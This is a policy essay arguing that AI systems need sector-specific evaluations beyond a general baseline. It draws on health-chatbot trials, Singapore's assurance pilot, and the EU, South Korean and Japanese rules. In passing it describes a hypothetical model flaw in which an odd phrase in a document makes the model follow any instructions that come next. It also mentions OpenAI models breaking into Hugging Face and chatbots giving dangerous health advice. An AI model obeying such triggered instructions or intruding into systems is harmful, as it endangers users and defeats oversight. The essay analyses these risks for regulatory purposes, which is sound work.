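The number of people injured by a model's errors depends on how often the model is used, the share of uses with a serious error, the share of those errors that nobody catches, and the chance that an uncaught error injures someone. A test of the model can at best estimate the share of uses with a serious error. Suppose that share is 1% at both a shop and a clinic, and each uses the model 10,000 times a month, so each has 100 serious errors. The clinic's doctors catch 80 of theirs, and one in ten of the other 20 injures a patient, so two patients are injured each month. The shop's customers may catch none of its errors and lose nothing worse than a parcel.

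The same error rates can also have different consequences in different settings. A tool might, for example, detect 90% of cases of a dangerous infection and give a false alarm for 5% of people who don't have it. On a hospital ward where 20% of patients have the infection, 1,000 patients produce 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of alarms are correct. In a phone app where only 0.5% of users have it, 10,000 users produce 45 correct alarms and about 498 false ones, so only 8% are correct. App users who get eleven false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them.

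Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give the example of an industrial model that predicts equipment failures. The model has little direct effect. The risk comes from how operators interpret the prediction, how the maintenance schedule changes, and how false alarms affect the operators' trust.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. Between 33% and 48% of questions about symptoms or the care of a condition got a high-risk response, compared with 8–12% of requests for general health information. Even within health, the risk depends heavily on what the person is asking for.

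The main exceptions are hazards such as help with growing a pathogen, which the baseline already covers.

### What general tests of medical knowledge missed

The second premise would be weaker if a baseline with enough medical questions could replace testing with real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a directly relevant randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

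Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

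The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group of 301 people used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person did at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

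The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Participants | Model alone | Mentioned in the chat with a participant | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 314 | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone identified the right course of action in 64.7% of cases (GPT-4o), 48.8% (Llama 3) and 55.5% (Command R+). People using them did so in under 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

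The table suggests that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, even when the models mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at picking the right ones.

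The models themselves also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The second test was a set of 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted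 which action the real participants chose, and did not predict which conditions they named.

So a baseline that included a medical exam and simulated patients would still have missed the problem. A regulator could add trials with real people, which might catch it, but the baseline would then need separate trials for patients, bank customers, grid operators and teachers, and the shop's supplier would have to pay for all of them. The second premise is therefore more about cost than about what is possible.

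### Whether the verdict changes

A regulator who saw only the models' scores for naming conditions would probably have been impressed. What the trial does to that verdict depends on the acceptance criterion:

- If a chatbot has to help people more than their usual sources do, all three fail.
- If it only has to leave people's choice of care no worse than before, there was no sign that any of them failed.
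- If people have to be at least as good at recognising serious conditions, the chatbots look bad, because the control group was 1.57 times as likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of the more serious ones.

The trial shows clearly that a good score didn't bring a benefit, and it gives some evidence of a safety problem. It does not show that the chatbots led more people to a wrong decision than a search engine would have. A regulator who had asked the models for a course of action as well as a diagnosis would also have had doubts before the trial, since even GPT-4o chose the wrong course of action more than a third of the time. The difference between the score and the trial's results came partly from testing with real users and partly from asking the right medical question.

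The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache might read the answers more carefully, or might panic. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed with the scenarios.

### Newer systems

The more serious limit is that the participants took part between August and October 2024, using models that are now far out of date. Three studies from 2026 help show whether the gap has narrowed.

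The most encouraging study comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot. The users described their own symptoms rather than acting out a case. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the chatbot chose itself. Afterwards, 1,228 users reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five best guesses.

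The versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The right diagnosis was in the top five 77.5% of the time with standard questions and 72.1% with freely chosen ones, a difference that could be chance. The gain from asking questions suggests that designers can fix a good part of the first loss in the earlier trial, where users didn't tell the chatbot enough. All the versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, so the gain came from the design of the conversation, not a stronger model.

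But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user did next. In the earlier trial, participants left out of their answers about half of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation, and we can't tell from the Google study whether that has improved. A list of five is also easier to get right than a decision about whether to call an ambulance.

The other two studies are less reassuring. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances to get 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These were written cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens to real users.

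In the study of real ChatGPT conversations, the share of high-risk responses rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2, the newest version in the study. This is a reason not to assume that newer models are safer in this use. It isn't good evidence that they are more dangerous, because users weren't randomly assigned to versions and may bring harder questions to a model they trust more.

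The gap seems to have narrowed where designers made the chatbot ask questions. We don't yet know whether ordinary people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one, because none of the three studies made that comparison. The third premise has decent support for chatbots that advise the public about symptoms. Trials with clinicians should be considered separately, because clinicians know what to look for.

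### What testers chose to test in Singapore

The evidence so far is about medical advice, but Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot covered ten industries, and almost all of the products in it were already in use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot from February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), it brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had generative AI applications, including hospitals, banks and an airport. The rules required an outside tester to test the whole application, not just its model.

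Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks. They were useful for things like toxic language, leaks of data and security, which are much the same from one product to the next. For most other questions the testers had to make their own material:

- Standard Chartered, a bank, was concerned that emails drafted for its wealth managers might break the rules on investment advice.
- MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening job candidates, needed a comparison of outcomes by sex and race because of recruitment law.
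- Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered.

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a case at Changi General Hospital that shows what a general test can miss. The hospital had built a system that summarises reports on colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) and recommends when the patient should come back. The hospital had been checking the summaries with a popular off-the-shelf score. Such a score may give every fact in the report the same weight, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps can be useless however good the rest is.

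The testing firm, SoftServe, worked with the hospital on a more detailed check. Specialists labelled about 100 past reports with the correct recommendation and the correct values for eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps. SoftServe turned the medical guideline into a computer program and compared the system's facts and recommendations with the specialists' answers.

Sometimes the system got a fact wrong and still gave the right recommendation, because another fact led to the same advice. A test of recommendations alone would have passed those cases. For another patient, the same mistake could change the follow-up date.

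The pilot also included a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. The testers scored its answers to inappropriate requests from 1 (it does exactly what the user asked) to 5 (it refuses and points to something safe). They warned in the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) that a score of 4.9 out of 5 could still conceal critical risks. For example, in 500 test cases, a chatbot could give the worst possible answer 12 times and still average 4.9 if its other 488 answers were perfect.

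The pilot can't show how often general tests pass a product that should fail, because the organisers didn't ask for the results, which stayed with the companies. Many of the testers also sell this kind of testing, so they would be unlikely to report that a free benchmark was enough. The pilot does support the second premise, because 13 of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating suitable test data even though they knew which product they were testing. An evaluator writing one baseline for everybody would know much less about each product. The work has continued as a permanent programme since July 2025, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI policies.

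### Whether experts can write the missing tests

The clearest support for the fourth premise is the colonoscopy test, which depended on people who knew which eight facts mattered. The symptom trials also give some support. The doctors in the British trial agreed on one right course of action for every scenario, but they revised the scenarios until they did, so agreement might be harder to reach on everyday cases.

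There is encouraging evidence that experts can judge systems more capable than themselves. In 517 of the Fitbit cases, the Google researchers gave the conversation to clinicians and asked for their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, though the clinicians couldn't ask the patient anything, as they would in a normal consultation. Other clinicians then ranked the lists without knowing who had written them or what the diagnosis was. They put the chatbot's first more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. So clinicians could, at least on average, recognise good work that their colleagues hadn't matched.

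Experts are often short of time. At Changi General Hospital, the team struggled to get a scoring guide that covered every situation and to get busy specialists to check each improvement. Its 100 reports couldn't capture the variety of real ones. Even with no failures in 100 reports, a failure rate of 3% would still be plausible, by the rule of three (3/n).

Evaluators need statistics as well as knowledge of the field, and testing firms can also make statistical mistakes. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, it takes about 92,000, and 10,000 would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure.

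CSET points out that the results of tests with people can depend even on a participant's mood that day. A sector evaluation needs enough participants to average this out, and a regulator should be careful about drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

### Could one demanding rule for all AI be enough?

Someone could accept all of this and still see no need for a sector layer. A single rule for AI in every field could require each provider to test its whole system with realistic inputs and representative users, set a limit, and meet it. Companies would deal with one set of rules, which would also cover new kinds of products that don't fit clearly into one sector.

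Two companies that sell colonoscopy summarisers could both comply with this rule and still give patients very different protection. One might use a general score for summary quality and set its limit at 90%, while the other checks the eight facts and accepts one wrong fact in 1,000. The AI regulator could set the limit itself, but it would have to know how much harm a missed polyp does and how often a doctor would spot the mistake. It would therefore need to bring in specialists and write a rule for this field, which would create a sector layer inside a horizontal agency.

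Bisconti and Galisai come to a similar conclusion about technical standards. General standards can require risk management, documentation and certain families of tests, but they can't set sensible error limits for every sector, because a miss rate that is fine for moderating online content would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. The limits would go into sector profiles, which add one field's metrics, conditions and acceptance criteria to the general methods. A clinical profile might set a minimum detection rate for a stated range of how common the disease is, which would deal with the infection tool described above. A railway profile could use the same family of tests with different limits.

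Supporters of a horizontal regime are right that sectors can share test methods, but the limits cannot be common to all of them. There is little reason for medicine and rail each to invent a way of testing whether a system copes with unusual input.

### Could existing sector law be enough?

The opposite position is that the AI baseline is the unnecessary layer. Regulators of medical devices, banks and railways already have inspectors, legal powers and long experience of what goes wrong in their fields. To them, a language model is one more component of a product, and the seller has to show that the product works.

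A general baseline probably adds little for some products. For example, a company might train a small model on X-rays, sell it only to hospitals, and have to prove to the device regulator that it works there.

The case for relying only on sector regulators is much weaker when many sectors use the same model. Suppose a shop, a clinic and a power company all use a model with the same flaw. When a certain odd phrase appears in a document, the model follows whatever instructions come next. At the clinic, a referral letter containing the phrase produces a strange summary. At the power company, a maintenance note containing it leads the model to recommend disconnecting the wrong line. Each regulator sees one isolated incident in one product and has no reason to look at the other's field. Perhaps neither has any power over the model's developer, the only one who can properly fix the flaw. The shop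 may have no specialist regulator.

Shared models also remove the usual protection of having many separate products. If three products rely on unrelated models, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day, the chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three instead rely on one model with the same 1% chance of failure, and fail whenever it does, the chance is 1%, or ten thousand times higher. A regulator who looks at one product at a time would miss this added risk.

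Some dangers aren't specific to any sector. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face weren't serving patients or bank customers at the time, so it is hard to see which sector's tests would have covered them.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that having two layers can create gaps, where each authority assumes the other is responsible for a particular safeguard. For example, each might leave the odd phrase for the other to check. That is a good reason to write down who checks what, but it doesn't make either layer unnecessary.

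### The cost of waiting

The objection that deserves the most sympathy is that extra tests delay systems that would help people. In many places, people who would use a chatbot can't see a good doctor instead. The study of ChatGPT health advice notes that where clinicians are scarce, a model's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it. If a regulator holds back a careful medical chatbot for a year, people will ask a general one in the meantime.

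Whether a test is worth the delay depends on its length. Suppose a system would prevent B serious injuries a month, and there is a probability p that it has a hidden flaw that would cause H injuries before anyone noticed. If the test is sure to find the flaw, a delay of d months is worthwhile as long as

d × B < p × H, or d < pH/B

Suppose an AI system would prevent 10 injuries a month, but there is a 20% chance it has a flaw that would cause 100. Testing for the flaw would then prevent 20 injuries on average, which justifies delaying release by at most two months. A three-week test is worth the wait, but the delay from a year-long test would lead to far more injuries than the test prevents. If a test often misses the flaw, it justifies a shorter delay.

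By this measure, the tests described above compare fairly well. The colonoscopy test took around 30 hours of work. Testing Synapxe's chatbot took about four weeks and $220.80 of computing. But most teams in the pilot used only a few hundred test cases, too few to rule out rare failures. The British trial was much larger, but the researchers collected its data in under eight weeks and paid the 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. The trial was not published in a journal until 2026, by which time the models were obsolete. Long waits tend to come from the procedures around a test, and in Europe the cost of those procedures depends on how regulators combine their rules.

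Tests can also improve a product. In Google's trial of five designs, letting the user lead worked worst, which a company that skipped the trial might not have learned. Regulators also have options between full release and none. Where nobody yet knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. This suits a symptom chatbot, whose mistakes are mostly separate and partly correctable, but it is a poor way to test whether the power company's system can black out a city.

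### How far the argument goes

The first premise is well supported, as is the second if it means that a baseline covering every context would be absurdly expensive. The fourth holds where experts have the time and someone checks the statistics. The third is the most disputable. Trials support it for chatbots that give medical advice to the public, but they mostly tested models that are now old, and a regulator can't apply the result to banks or power grids without evidence from those fields. The argument therefore doesn't show how many sectors need additional evaluations.

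It doesn't show that a sector is the right unit for extra evaluations, either. The two health products in Singapore needed almost entirely different tests, since one had to be tested on counting polyps and the other on refusing dangerous requests. A sector evaluation makes sense when the products in a field have enough in common, such as the same kinds of patients, legal duties or few specialists who can say what a serious error is. Otherwise it might be better to require evidence for each use instead of setting rules by sector.

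## Deciding which sectors and uses need an extra layer

A regulator can attach an extra evaluation to a sector, a use or a function. A sector is a field of activity with its own institutions and usually its own regulator, such as health care or banking. A use is a task that people give a system in a particular setting, such as summarising records for a clinic's doctors. A function is the role the system's output plays in that task. The output may inform someone or recommend a decision, or the system may make the decision and even carry it out.

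Hospital scheduling shows why a sector label alone is too broad. If a hospital uses AI to book follow-up appointments after doctors have decided how soon each patient should return, the software belongs to the health sector, but its typical mistake is a double booking, which staff notice when both patients arrive. Few people would want a clinical trial for this use. If the hospital later lets the software decide which patients can wait longest for an operation, the software is still scheduling in a hospital, but its function has changed and a mistake could kill someone.

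A sector label can also be too narrow. The study of 15,555 real ChatGPT conversations showed that people ask general chatbots about their symptoms, and a rule for AI in hospitals and clinics would not cover those conversations. So a regulator also has to consider uses and functions, and needs criteria for choosing among them.

### Seven criteria

- Severity is how bad a plausible error could be, from a wasted afternoon to a death.
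- Irreversibility is a separate matter. A bank can unfreeze an account within days, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again.
- Exposure is the number of people the system affects, including those who never chose to use it.
- The ability to notice and contest an error depends on what people can see. As Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out, someone affected by an important decision needs a clear explanation and a way to challenge it.
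- Vulnerability is higher for children, people in a crisis, and people who can't do without the service.
- Shared failures occur when one fault affects many deployments at the same time.
- Gaps in existing oversight are harms that no regulator currently checks for, or has the power to stop.

Scoring each criterion from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores can let a low score cancel out a high one. A system that sets radiation doses for twenty patients a year would get low scores for exposure and shared failures, even though an overdose would be fatal.

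It seems better to ask first whether a plausible error could do serious harm without somebody reliably catching it in time. If so, the use probably needs more than the baseline. Exposure, vulnerability and shared failures affect how demanding the evaluation should be. Existing oversight affects whether the regulator has to create a new evaluation or can add to one that companies already go through.

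### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five uses. The entries are rough judgements about a typical product of each kind.

| | Hospital scheduling | Companion chatbot used by teenagers | Credit scoring | Agent controlling a power grid | Coding assistant used on pacemaker software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Delay | Self-harm, isolation | Lost home or business | Blackout, deaths | Death |
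| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually | Not always | Partly | Not the deaths | Not for the patient |
| People exposed | One hospital's patients | Possibly millions | Every applicant | Everyone on the grid | Everyone with the device |
| Will people notice and contest it? | Yes, quickly | Often not | Only with an explanation | Not in time | Engineers might, patients can't |
| Vulnerability | Some patients | High | People short of money | People on medical equipment at home | High |
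| Shared failures | Few | One update reaches every user | Several lenders may use one model | A fault can spread between regions | Several makers may use one assistant |
| Existing oversight | Hospital management | Patchy | Usually a financial regulator | Usually an energy regulator | Medical-device regulator |
| Extra evaluation? | No, unless it sets priorities | Yes, probably a new one | Yes, added to existing checks | Yes, before connection | Yes, but of the pacemaker's software |

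In credit scoring, shared failures can take away a rejected applicant's usual remedy, which is to try another lender. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same model and data, all three will reject the same one in 20. Real lenders are somewhere in between, because they often rely on the same credit records.

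The power company's earlier system only recommended which lines to disconnect. The agent disconnects them itself, perhaps within a second, so an operator can't catch a mistake first. That change of function is the main reason to evaluate the agent before anyone connects it to a live power grid.

The companion chatbot is the hardest case for a regime based on sectors. Its maker may sell it as entertainment, and a teenager who talks to it every night about being lonely isn't a patient, a pupil or a bank customer. It is also hard to test. If five million teenagers use it and one in 100,000 is seriously harmed each year, that is 50 teenagers. If a year-long trial with 3,000 participants found no serious harm, it would rule out only rates above one in 1,000 (by the rule of three), or 5,000 teenagers a year. An evaluation could check how the chatbot responds when a user mentions suicide, but the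 regulator would also need data from real use.

Dangerous bugs in pacemaker code written with the coding assistant could severely harm patients, so the extra evaluation should test whether the manufacturer's checks still work when AI writes the code. The manufacturer has to check the code whoever wrote it. Programmers also use the same assistant to build shop websites, and the baseline should cover its ability to write malware. If human reviewers miss 10% of dangerous bugs in the pacemaker code and tests miss 10% of the bugs the reviewers missed, 1% reach patients. But if the assistant misunderstood the specification and also wrote the tests, the tests may repeat the misunderstanding and miss all the bugs it caused. In that case, 10% of those bugs reach patients.

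### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, if the AI is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must go through a third-party conformity assessment. The second is through a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Health care isn't one of the eight. Medical AI mostly qualifies as high-risk through product law, although the list includes emergency patient triage as an essential service.

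The list includes credit scoring but has no entry for booking hospital appointments, companion chatbots or coding assistants. A listed use isn't always high-risk, because under certain conditions a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and register the system in an EU database.

The requirements differ between uses on the list. According to the text of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a lender must assess how a credit-scoring system would affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how they can complain. Operators of infrastructure systems are exempt. This mostly fits the criteria, because someone who is refused a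 loan needs a way to complain, while a complaint process won't prevent a blackout.

Whether the list covers the grid agent depends on the meaning of "safety component". According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list covers infrastructure AI only if the AI is intended as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, changed the definition in July 2026. Lawmakers worried that the old definition was unclear and would make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends doesn't qualify.

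A system that isn't intended to prevent danger can still be a safety component. The definition still includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, and a new paragraph applies this even to components that would otherwise be excluded because they serve convenience or efficiency. In a lift, for example, an AI program that detects a hand in the door is a safety component because of its purpose. A program that shortens waiting times is one only if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors are open.

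A grid agent meant to save money could therefore be a safety component because of what happens when it fails. It is less clear how this fits with the list's requirement that the provider intend it as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes the infrastructure entry as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that must all be met. The company could argue that the entry doesn't cover its agent, which is concerning because this is the most dangerous of the five cases.

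### South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide. The Act treats AI as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and is likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, or to pose a risk to them. The law firm Shin & Kim lists recruitment and loan screening among these areas. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* also includes decisions about eligibility for public services and the assessment of schoolchildren, and allows the government to add other areas by decree.

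According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the duties include explaining results, protecting users, providing for human supervision and keeping records. Operators must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put the AI into a product. This is weaker than a duty to do the assessment, and much weaker than a duty to meet an acceptance criterion.

The category covers very little so far. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the category applied to fully automated systems in critical sectors, and that the government knew of no domestic service that qualified. Fully self-driving cars might qualify later. Of the five cases, the grid agent would be the most obvious candidate. A credit-scoring system would presumably fall outside the category as long as a bank employee makes the final decision.

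By contrast, the EU's draft guidelines make clear that having a person in the process doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The EU's approach is more convincing, because a person's presence doesn't establish that they will catch errors. A loan officer who signs off 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A sector evaluation should test whether that is enough time, so the officer's involvement can't be a reason to skip the evaluation.

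Critics have called the Korean Act both too broad and too narrow. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, objected that the Act's broad definitions would cover ordinary tools. Korean civil society groups said that the category of qualifying systems was far too narrow (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Both complaints have some merit, because the areas in the Act are broad but the government interprets them narrowly. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* blames the drafting, which left the definition unclear and left the ministry to decide which systems qualify.

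### Intended purpose and actual use

In the EU, classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. The provider also makes the first decision about whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. A company can therefore avoid the extra layer by selling a general-purpose chatbot and forbidding lenders, in the terms of service, to use it for credit decisions.

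The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly close this loophole. If a company presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones, those uses become part of the system's intended purpose and it is classified as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising shows a loan officer using the product. The guidelines aren't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

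A provider still seems able to keep its system off the high-risk list if its instructions, contracts and advertising all clearly exclude credit decisions, even though some lenders use the system for them. Those lenders then take on the provider's duties, as does anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Normally the original provider has to help by sharing technical documents and known weaknesses. But under the 2026 amendment, it doesn't have to if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same disclaimer can therefore keep the provider out of the extra layer and leave the lender without the information it needs for its own evaluation.

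Shifting responsibility to the user makes some sense when the user is a bank, but it does not protect a teenager who confides in a general chatbot or someone who asks it about chest pain.

There are still good reasons to start with intended purpose. The provider knows it before release and can plan tests around it, and evaluators need to know who the users are and what they are trying to do. It also seems unfair to hold a provider responsible for every strange thing people do against its instructions.

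The trigger could instead be foreseeable use. The EU already takes a similar approach in its new ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a system. Similarly, a rule for health advice could require a provider whose chatbot will foreseeably advise people about symptoms to either pass a health evaluation or reliably stop the chatbot from giving such advice.

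Almost every use of a general chatbot is foreseeable. People will ask it about tax, divorce, wiring and mushrooms, and a provider can't complete a separate evaluation for each before release. A rule that requires extra evaluation for foreseeable uses therefore needs to be limited to those where the harm would be severe or the users especially vulnerable.

Another option is to wait and decide based on how people use the system. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, and a random sample of 10,000 includes 200 about symptoms. The true share is then probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, or roughly two million conversations a month. Health is a small share of the chatbot's use, but the chatbot may be advising more people about it than any clinic does. The trigger for an extra layer should therefore be the number of such conversations rather than their percentage.

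Observed use is the best evidence of what a system is for in practice, but it is available only after people have started using the system. Someone also has to classify private conversations to gather it, and a provider that would rather not know how its system is used can avoid looking. It would be reckless to wait for this evidence before deciding whether the grid agent needs an extra layer.

It probably makes sense to use all three triggers. Intended purpose would determine what a provider has to test before release, foreseeable use would add the few cases where a disclaimer isn't good enough, and observed use would add those nobody predicted. The EU responds to observed use only slowly. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but this changes the rules for a whole category, not for a single product that people use beyond its stated purpose. A type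 of system that was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply also stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and a change in use, such as two million new conversations about symptoms, doesn't count. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Where twenty jurisdictions have sector rules

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (August 2026), shows where governments have written sector rules for general-purpose AI. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, so it leaves out the United States and China.

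Five researchers searched the original texts, not summaries, of laws, regulations, official guidance and strategies up to 30 July 2026. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such AI. They then recorded every provision on four subjects: systemic risk assessment; evaluation and verification; prohibitions and the monitoring of serious incidents; and incident reporting. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

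Of the 101 documents they kept, 25 govern a single sector. These contain 97 of the 382 provisions, spread over nine sectors:

| Sector | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Financial services | 21 |
| Digital | 17 |
| Criminal law | 12 |
| Democracy and elections | 11 |
| Courts | 10 |
| Children's safety | 9 |
| Health | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Market competition | 4 |

All 25 documents come from ten of the 20 jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, France, India, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The other ten (Canada, Chile, the EU, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland) have none.

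The ten jurisdictions counted as "none" may still regulate AI in hospitals or banks, because the study left out rules that apply to software or AI in general. The EU, for one, regulates software in medical devices. The counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict the rules are or whether anyone follows them. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the world.

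Schwab and colleagues found that sector rules grow out of relationships that predate general-purpose AI, such as the one between a financial regulator and its banks. All five financial documents are formally non-binding, but because the regulator already supervises the firms, they face some real pressure to follow 15 of the 21 provisions. In education, the researchers found only guidance that didn't meet their thresholds for serious harm.

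This is a practical way to start, because an existing regulator can act quickly. But it tends to add rules where oversight already exists, whereas the criterion about gaps would direct attention to areas without any. Taiwan's 2026 risk classification framework partly remedies this by giving sector authorities a standing duty to classify AI risks across 15 domains. Even there, somebody would have to decide which authority is responsible for a companion chatbot.

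## Health care: from general tests to clinical evidence

The Japan AI Safety Institute wrote both a general baseline for evaluating AI safety and a version for health care, so comparing the two shows what changes when a baseline becomes a sector evaluation. The health care version, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector*, came out in April 2026 and applies the baseline's ten headings to companies that build health products on large language models.

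The guide covers only products that work with text and don't count as medical devices. Japanese law already requires approval or certification for medical devices, such as software that supports a diagnosis. That leaves tools that help doctors find information or write records, as well as health chatbots, mental health apps and medication reminders for the public. The guide would probably cover the clinic's summariser if the clinic were in Japan. Providers evaluate the whole product, including its databases, screens and terms of use. They also consider people who use it as though it were a medical device, such as a doctor who treats a general chatbot's answer as a diagnosis.

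The institute gives two reasons for evaluating health products separately. A wrong answer can directly affect someone's life or health, and the products handle genetic data, medical histories and other information that Japanese law specially protects. The danger to health is the better reason for new tests. A leak of medical records does more harm than a leak of shopping lists, but the tests for both are much the same, so a stricter limit on leaks might be enough to protect medical records.

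### One heading through five phases

In the general guide, "control of toxic output" includes abusive language and help for terrorists. The health guide adds medically unfounded claims, emotional manipulation, and answers that make people dependent on a chatbot or discourage them from seeing a doctor, all of which can be polite and well meant. In 2023 an American organisation for people with eating disorders suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after it recommended calorie limits and ways to lose weight. Many websites give similar advice, but it is dangerous here mainly because the people asking may have an eating disorder.

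Suppose a company is building a similar chatbot and follows the guide through its five phases:

1. **Product design.** The company lists the kinds of harmful answer, ranks them by severity and sets an acceptance criterion for each. It might accept one calorie target per 10,000 conversations with users who mention an eating disorder.
2. **Model selection.** It compares the safety scores and documentation of several models, and chooses one that can meet those criteria.
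3. **Product implementation.** It adds filters for questions and answers, and instructions about what the model must not do. If a user mentions suicide, the chatbot switches to a more cautious mode and gives the number of a helpline.
4. **Product verification.** Testers try to provoke dangerous advice, medical experts review the answers, and the company compares the rate of dangerous responses with its criterion.
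5. **Product deployment and operation.** The company counts how often the filters step in, follows up users' reports, and watches for new problems when the model or the users' behaviour changes.

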